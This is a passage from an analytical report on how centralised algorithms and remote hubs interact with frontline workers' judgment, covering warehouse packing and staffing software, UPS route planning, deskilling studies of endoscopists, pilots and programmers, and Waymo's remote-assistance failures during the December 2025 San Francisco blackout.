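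The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, and randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, the share of targeted packages that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

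Fewer switches probably explain only part of the time saved. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, the fall from 29.5% to 23.8% would cut the average by about 2.5%. The rest may have come from packages that packers would otherwise have slowly squeezed into the smaller box instead of switching. If so, the packers who obeyed had also been losing time, but only those who switched had given the company a sign of the problem.

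Each switch was in effect an error report, but a poor one, because it recorded what the packer did and not why. If an item is larger than its entry in the database, the company should correct the entry, which would help with every later order for that item. If the arrangement is too fiddly to pack, the algorithm should leave more room. An algorithm that only predicts switches can work around both problems, but it leaves the wrong entry in the database.

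These reports also depend on packers being free to refuse the prescribed box. If Alibaba had made everyone use it, the log would have recorded perfect compliance.

### Amazon's plan to enforce its staffing software

Amazon has considered removing much of this freedom from its warehouse managers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises internal documents and messages that Business Insider obtained. Amazon is testing software that checks every few minutes where packages are building up and recommends moving workers between sections. The documents project savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year.

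Managers kept overriding the system. Some said it cut staff after a brief lull, pulled people out of sections that urgently needed them, or left packages circling the building that workers should have processed the first time. One asked whether it knew that a tall, heavy worker was better at a physical job than a small woman of 67.

These are plausible examples of local knowledge that the central plan lacked, but IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that some managers kept staff to protect their own section's productivity. Amazon's documents describe sites that kept too many people and altered time records to hide the extra hours. A manager may be right that a section is busy and still be wrong to keep five people there if another section needs them more.

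Amazon's answer, according to a planning document, was that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a few US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early document.

IT之家 also reports a serious argument for enforcement, that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers kept changing its plans. But the car-parts retailer solved this problem by enforcing its tool's advice in a random minority of shops. Amazon could enforce the plan on a random sample of shifts and compare the results with shifts where managers could still override it. It would learn which kinds of override help, while still receiving overrides as error reports.

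Workers sometimes depart from a system for reasons other than the quality of its decisions. Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres and describe how they resisted imposed productivity rates and being reduced to numbers. A worker who resists a tiring pace may be reporting a problem with the job that better forecasts of package volumes would not fix.

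### How UPS replaced its drivers' route planning

Drivers at UPS once did part of the route planning themselves. The company's engineers drew up a base route, a continuous path through all the streets in an area, and expected drivers to follow it roughly and adjust it using their judgment. A driver would look at the first few packages in the van, work out a sequence, deliver them and repeat. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company replaced this with ORION, software that gives each of its 55,000 US drivers a sequence for the day's stops, typically 140 to 160.

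The first version looked for the cheapest sequence that met every promised delivery time. UPS staff followed its routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. They found that:

- the sequence varied so much from day to day that it no longer matched the way the van was loaded, and drivers would have to hunt for packages;
- businesses received deliveries late in the day, when the driver was due to collect from them;
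- drivers lost the regular pattern that let them avoid, for instance, a school as the children came out;
- the maps showed some customers in the wrong place.

The company had delivered packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a good route. Its staff spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single route, to discover what the software was missing. In the second version, the software looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost, where

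total cost = travel + waiting + lateness + penalty for unusual position.

The last term penalises departures from the base route. If a shop has usually been between the third and tenth stop, putting it twentieth incurs a penalty, but the software can still do so if that saves enough elsewhere. UPS also increased the penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

Holland and colleagues report that ORION, UPS's routing software, adjusts the base route better than drivers do on average. UPS expected the software to cut driving by 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day, and to save $300 million to $400 million. A finance team outside the project verified the benefits. The study compared performance before and after each site adopted the software, without random assignment, and all five authors worked for UPS.

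UPS's own earlier instructions caused some of the waste that ORION removed. During a demonstration ride, the vice president of industrial engineering asked whether "all these years we have been telling our drivers to do the wrong thing". UPS had trained drivers to follow the base route and rewarded them for doing so. A before-and-after comparison therefore shows that the new central plan beat drivers who were partly following the old one, which is a weaker test than comparing it with drivers who were free to use their own judgment.

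Drivers can also be understandably wrong about ORION, because they can't easily work out from behind the wheel how one stop affects the rest of the day. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a ride-along on which the software sometimes sent the driver past several homes with deliveries due and had him come back later. Stopping on the first pass, as most people would want to, could have made a promised delivery late or ruled out a better sequence for the remaining stops.

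Holland and colleagues admit that ORION "misses many elements that a human would easily notice" and that some drivers can do better. When staff in the field thought a route was wrong, or couldn't see how to handle a local condition, they could press a key to send their question and all the relevant data to the specialists who maintained the algorithm. The specialists replied, and they used the reports to improve the algorithm and find faulty data. Such a message is a much better error report than a switched box because it includes the sender's reason and gets a reply.

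Moving local knowledge to the centre took a lot of work. A member of the deployment team spent an average of six days preparing each route, which included correcting the maps and training people. At that rate, preparing every driver's route would take about 330,000 working days. A modern system could presumably get much of this knowledge from location data, which UPS already used to correct its maps.

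### What Amazon wanted to learn from its drivers

Amazon's drivers frequently leave the computed route, and the company tried to learn from the routes they had chosen. In an announcement, Amazon listed information that drivers have and the software lacks, such as which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops they can serve together. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), a team at Amazon Web Services, add that planning methods minimise measures such as time and distance, which may not be what drivers care about.

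In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to put this knowledge into software. *Just Passing Through*, by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, reports that it offered $175,000 in prizes and drew 2,285 participants. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes the data, which covered 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five US metropolitan areas. Contestants had to predict the sequence of stops an experienced driver would follow. Wu and colleagues' entry used past routes to learn the order in which drivers visit a city's zones, then applied standard route-planning methods to arrange the stops inside each zone.

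The competition supports the idea that drivers' choices contain patterns a company can learn. It is weaker evidence that those choices were good, because the scoring rewarded routes that resembled past ones and nobody drove the new routes. A model could score well by copying a habit that wastes ten minutes a day, although Amazon had rated the quality of the past routes, which reduces this risk. Routes from 2018 also contain no information about a water main that burst this morning, so the company still needs drivers who are free to change course.

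### A trucker who is too tired to drive

Long-distance truckers have traditionally had more independence than delivery drivers. Levy's *Data Driven* describes how that independence has shrunk since US rules began to require electronic devices that log their hours. The rules are meant to stop tired people from driving, but the devices also help trucking companies monitor drivers more closely.

Levy's book reproduces messages between a truck driver and a dispatcher, an office worker who directs drivers. According to Overdrive, the driver was apparently asleep while the dispatcher kept asking through the company's system why he wasn't getting back to work, sometimes sending messages only a minute apart. The dispatcher could see that the truck was stopped, but only the driver could judge how tired he was.

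One exchange can't show how often this happens, but it exposes a gap in the other evidence, which measures overrides by profit, stock or time. A driver who ignores the messages and sleeps for another hour will deliver late. If the sleep prevented a crash, no company record will show it, so a study of delivery times would count a valuable override as a mistake.

### When it pays to let people change the plan

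In these cases, overrides tend to help when the person knows a relevant fact that the system lacks, as with new car parts, or when the system leaves out a cost that matters to the company, such as the work of unpacking. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer. Managers improved on the model's forecasts when it had little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when other people pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's.

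Workers should override the plan only when they know something the centre doesn't and that information outweighs what the centre knows about everyone else. A driver who knows that a street is closed should leave the route, because information about the other stops doesn't change the closure. A warehouse manager who knows that one section is busy should probably ask before keeping its staff, because another section may need them more.

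Workers' overrides can also be worthwhile when fewer than half of them improve on the system's recommendation. Imdahl describes planners who reviewed a system's recommended orders, changed 3.5% of them and improved about 40% of those they changed. If a good change prevents an expensive shortage and a bad one only leaves a few extra boxes in the storeroom, the changes could save money overall.

Imdahl and two colleagues also developed a way to choose which orders planners should see. Let p be the value of an improvement, s the average loss when the planner doesn't improve the order, c the cost of the planner's time, and q the chance that the planner will improve this order. A review then pays if

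q > (s + c) / (p + s).

Suppose an improvement is worth $200, reviews that don't produce one lose an average of $1, and each review takes $2 of the planner's time. Reviews would then pay if more than about 1.5% of them led to an improvement. Planners changed 3.5% of all orders, and 40% of those changes were improvements. They therefore improved about 1.4% of all orders, so reviewing every order would lose a little money. When the system automated more than 70% of the orders, planners changed 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those changes were improvements. They therefore improved about 2.8% of the orders they saw, so these reviews would pay.

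If the two sets of figures are comparable, automation would prevent at least 55% of the unhelpful changes but also at least 40% of the helpful ones. No one would check the automated orders and report when a recommendation had become wrong, either. A company could reduce this problem by sending planners a small random sample of these orders to review.

### What happened to the workers' skill

None of these studies tested how well people could still make decisions after a company had taken away their discretion. Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit, and the buyers in their study kept practising because their decisions still stood in most shops. The Alibaba experiment lasted only two weeks.

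UPS comes closest to a case of lost skill. Its van loaders used to memorise up to three base routes so they could put packages on the right shelf. From 2003, printed labels showed the van and shelf, so loaders no longer had to learn the routes. UPS did this deliberately, partly because good loaders had become hard to find and keep. Holland and colleagues don't report whether drivers can still plan a good sequence without ORION. UPS could test this by giving some drivers a loaded van and no sequence for a day.

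The same paper offers some evidence that people learned from the software. Sites kept improving in their second year with ORION, partly because it helped local planners estimate how long each van's work would take and see how the base route affected the day's sequence. They used this to assign packages better and redraw the base routes. Unlike the airline dispatchers of the 1990s, the planners could see how their plans turned out.

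ORION's limits on each customer's position came from delivery records from when drivers adjusted their own routes, and Amazon's competition also used routes that people had partly chosen. If drivers follow the software more closely, their future routes will reflect more of its choices, and companies will learn less from those routes about what drivers know.

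## Measured skill loss: endoscopists, pilots and programmers

The only way to show deskilling is to take the tool away and test what people can do without it. Researchers have tested doctors, pilots and programmers this way, and UPS could do the same with its drivers.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

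Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the endoscopist's screen. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the researchers could see how endoscopists performed without AI during a period when they used it on other days. All 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table covers about three months before the AI was introduced and three months after.

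| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so the endoscopists may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

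### What else changed in the Polish centres

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

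The figures for colonoscopies with AI allow two explanations. Perhaps the patients were similar, the endoscopists' unaided detection fell by 6 points, and the AI made up about half of the loss. Or perhaps the endoscopists were as good as ever, the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the AI raised detection by 3 points, as it is meant to. (Even that 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.)

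Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. That counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection fell without it.

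One centre also accounts for much of the fall. Its rate, initially the highest, dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, which the researchers acknowledge could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. In the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

Even if the fall is real, it could reflect a loss of attention rather than skill. The researchers suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

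### Replies and later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published reply with the same title, argue that some loss of unaided skill need not be harmful. They think endoscopists with reliable AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails, so they recommend regular practice with it off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Their idea is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the endoscopists got better at anything else.

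In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees might learn to look for the software's markings instead of growths. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was found. Among the six experienced endoscopists, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment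 for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small polyps, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. Nor can the Norwegian trial exclude a modest loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall of up to about 5 points. The less experienced group had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some deskilling.

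The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues note that endoscopists may naturally improve over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

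### Pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. While flying towards the airport, pilots flying by hand without the computer's steering cues missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

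The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and charts. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where a pilot who can't land must break off the approach. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner described keeping track of this to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

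The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight triggered it at least four times. This suggests that a frontline worker overseen by a hub may notice an error and still be unable to correct it.

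Mengelkoch and colleagues had earlier found the same split in people who stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight. Casner's pilots were still flying, and the computer was supposed to free them to follow the flight's progress. Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated.

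The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test before they began using automation. The test was also harder than a normal flight, since most of the pilots had never flown to the airport and the copilot had been told not to point out problems.

### What later aviation studies add

Manual skills fade with too little practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

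Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A hub that only asked its frontline workers whether they could still do the job might be misled in the same way.

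The best evidence that automation causes the loss comes from students. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, taught 59 undergraduates to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a hand-operated flight computer. She randomly assigned them to three groups, which did similar problems five times over nine weeks:

- one group always worked by hand;
- one alternated between working by hand and using a tablet;
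- one worked by hand in the first and last sessions and used the tablet in the three between.

The last group's performance declined most, followed by the alternating group's and then that of the group that always worked by hand. But only 46 students finished the study, and none had planned a flight before. Someone who has done these calculations for twenty years might keep the skill much longer.

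A later simulator study, *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared pilots who were flying regularly with pilots who had been away for up to two years, 24 in all. The skills of gathering information, combining it and estimating appeared to fade more than those of planning or communicating. The study tested time away from flying, not use of automation, but a packer who receives a finished list also gets less practice at gathering and combining information.

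### Programmers learning with an AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. All of them knew Python but had never used Trio. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

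The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people without AI did not.

Running into errors may have helped programmers learn. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio worked.

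The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
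| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, against 33% for the other 12. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been quicker learners anyway. The trial shows that giving people this AI reduced what they learned. Testing whether telling them to ask for explanations would fix the problem would require another trial, with people randomly assigned to use the AI in different ways.

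The quiz came straight after a session of about half an hour, so it also can't show what happens over months at work. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, but they tested only the assistant.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Casner's pilots had trained in navigation without a flight computer and then stopped practising, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never known Trio. Only the pilots' case is deskilling, but in either case an organisation may end up with people who can't work without the tool.

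An organisation that tests its staff every year and compares each person only with their own earlier scores would miss the second problem. Suppose experienced packers can spot 80% of odd orders, while packers who started after the central system arrived can spot 40%. Even if nobody's score changed, the depot's average would fall from 80% to 40% as the older packers retired. To detect this early, the company would have to compare new packers with earlier recruits at the same stage, or with recruits at a depot that hadn't joined the system.

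The remedies differ too. A pilot who used to navigate well may need only occasional practice, but a new programmer needs time to make mistakes and work out what caused them. An organisation that has lost all its experienced people may have nobody left to teach the skill.

AI doesn't always stop beginners from learning. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no loss after using it. In a study of only six people, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. These results probably differ from the programmers' because a trainee endoscopist still has to steer the camera and examine each growth the software marks, while a programmer can let an assistant do the whole task.

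### What a hub might do to practice

None of these studies involved a central hub. A hub could reduce practice further than a tool at the worker's side. An endoscopist with AI sees the same picture as the software, but a patrol officer who gets a description from a crime centre may never see the video behind it. Hubs also tend to take over tracking the wider situation, the kind of skill that Casner's pilots had trouble with. A packer working under a hub would still pack well but might lose the sense of what each garage normally orders.

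A hub could instead leave daily practice almost intact. Patrol officers still judge people and places on every call, and many calls involve no analyst. A hub can even teach, as the FAA's traffic managers did when airline staff had to ask them for routes. Skill loss probably depends on which decisions the hub takes over and whether it explains them.

A trial in colonoscopy, which already has a good measure of performance, could test this. Suppose a company offered a hub whose staff watched live video from many clinics with the help of AI and told endoscopists where to look. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the hub, AI in the room or neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what the hub adds to the effect of the AI.

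Before the trial and once a year for two years, every endoscopist would look for growths in the same kind of recorded video, without help. Experts would have marked the growths beforehand, so a change in patients couldn't affect the scores. Supervisors would need to watch the test, since between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group in Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies used AI anyway. The clinics would also switch off the hub and the AI on randomly chosen days and record detection rates and the time spent looking. If endoscopists did well on the videos but found fewer adenomas on those days, they would more likely have lost attention than skill. (The videos wouldn't test how well they steered the camera.)

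Trainees would need to be compared separately with trainees in the other groups who had done the same number of colonoscopies. After two years, some clinics would stop using the hub or the AI for three months and repeat the test, to see whether any lost skill returned.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If endoscopists' video scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 36 endoscopists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Endoscopists in the same clinic tend to have similar scores, so a trial that assigned whole clinics would need more endoscopists. With ten per clinic and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' scores, it would need about seven clinics in each group. Measuring trainees separately would require more clinics, since each clinic has only a few trainees.

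## Robotaxis that ask a remote centre for help

In most of the cases so far, a person on the spot received advice from a hub that relied on software. With robotaxis the roles are reversed: software drives the car, and people work at the hub, in some cases on another continent. Deskilling is not the main worry here, because a driving program doesn't lose skill when someone else answers a question for it. But the car may still need a correct answer in time, and a sensible fallback if none comes.

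### From question to answer

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described how its cars get help. The car's software sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it is confident enough to carry on. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean. Others ask the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

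Agents use different tools for different requests. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, says its agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the software's planned next action.

A Waymo agent usually answers within seconds. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime, and McNamara says the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone replies. When an answer arrives, the software can use or reject it. In one example, an agent suggested a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

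Waymo's agents can't steer the cars. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph.

McNamara, a former naval pilot, rejects the comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. A Waymo agent answers one question, then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. This uses staff efficiently, but an agent who gives a wrong answer may already be helping another car when the first car acts on that answer.

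Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 included a specialist team that also dealt with collisions and the police, so fewer were free to answer ordinary questions.

The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts it at 4,488 cars in late November, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to more than quadruple that. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in November, each would have covered about 64 cars. But McNamara says that the cars ask for help less often per mile than before, and that staffing will change accordingly. The ratio means little without the number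 of requests, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

### How a hub fills up

Suppose that each request takes an agent one minute. Seventy agents can then answer 4,200 requests an hour. The number of requests per car per hour that would keep them all busy is

(agents × 60) / (cars × minutes per request) = (70 × 60) / (3,000 × 1) = 1.4.

Delays start before that point, because requests don't arrive evenly. The table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and answer times vary around the average. The request rates and the one-minute average are invented.

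| Requests per car per hour | Average share of agents busy | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 90% | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 1.33 | 95% | about 10 seconds |
| 1.38 | 99% | about 50 seconds |
| 1.54 | 100% | rises by about 6 minutes every hour |

A hub like this becomes overloaded with little warning. When requests rise by less than 10%, from 1.26 to 1.38 per car per hour, the average wait grows from a few seconds to most of a minute. If requests rise another 12%, the queue never clears. If answers took 15 seconds instead of a minute, the limit would be 5.6 requests per car per hour, but the hub would become overloaded just as abruptly.

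By this calculation, a single hub keeps waits shorter on ordinary days. If Waymo split its 70 agents into seven city teams of ten, each 90% busy, the average wait would be about 40 seconds instead of 2 or 3, because an idle agent in one team couldn't help a busy one elsewhere. However, a shared pool works best when cars need help at different times, and a power cut can make hundreds of them ask at once.

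### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) described the day to California's utilities regulator.

The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. A car that had asked was designed to wait for an agent's permission before proceeding, so some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or sending them back to their depots.

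Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

That day the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if each crossing had taken a minute of an agent's time, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 100 minutes. So if Waymo had about as many agents in December as in February, the number of crossings that day doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have bunched in the evening or taken much longer than a minute. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent other kinds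 of requests.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also make delays compound. Smith has seen companies in the industry manage excess requests badly. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so an agent who answered requests in the order they arrived might help a car that couldn't move until someone helped the car in front. Smith presented this as speculation, but Waymo has since told the city that it has introduced a form of triage.

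Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff told the city that the company delayed the suspension because it wanted passengers to finish their trips and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back were too optimistic.

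### Moving a car with no driver

A firefighter who finds a taxi in the way can tell the driver to move it. With a robotaxi, firefighters first try hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

During the blackout, this second route to the hub was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way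 to a burning building.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of its records come from emergency calls and public complaints, so it thinks it missed many. It also says it can't easily separate the trouble caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout.

These delays are the clearest loss of local error correction in the robotaxi case. The firefighters and ambulance crews could see what was wrong and what needed to happen, and a driver in the car could have acted at once. Instead, the crews had to reach a distant office that was already short of staff, or move the car themselves. The director of the city's emergency department said first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the robotaxis. A similar failure had occurred before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers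 made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

### Letting the car decide more

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and concluded that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars cross dark junctions there with fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

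This change makes better use of the centre, which can detect that a third of the city has lost power, something no single car can do. One message about the blackout can then replace thousands of separate answers to cars. But the change also removes a check, because an agent is now less likely to be looking at a junction if the software misjudges it.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often agents used to stop a car from making a mistake. If they prevented one bad crossing in every thousand, removing the check entirely would allow about seven on a day like 20 December, and Waymo would have to weigh those against the delayed ambulance and the blocked streets. If agents nearly always agreed with the car, the check mostly caused delay. Senator Markey asked for a closely related figure, the share of requests in which an agent's input changed what the car planned to do, but Waymo declined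 to give it.

The cars also have to respond correctly to people directing traffic when signals fail, as police officers did at some junctions during the blackout. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026 for two faults, one of which was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that crosses dark junctions more readily but misreads an officer's signals would be worse than one that waits for a remote agent.

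Other companies describe different safeguards. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available if they are stretched, which limits the number of questions before a queue forms. (Southwest similarly cut its schedule in 2022.) Aurora runs driverless trucks, and Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that gets no reply should do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway.

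Smith also thinks this waiting behaviour is crucial. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which still relies on a person to take over.

City officials wanted more staff, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo needed to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in an emergency. The company didn't say when its capacity would grow. Koopman pointed out that an earthquake could strand far more cars than the blackout did. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies could cope with one. An earthquake might also cut the wireless link to the hub, in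 which case extra agents wouldn't help.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked a remote centre for help and promptly received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

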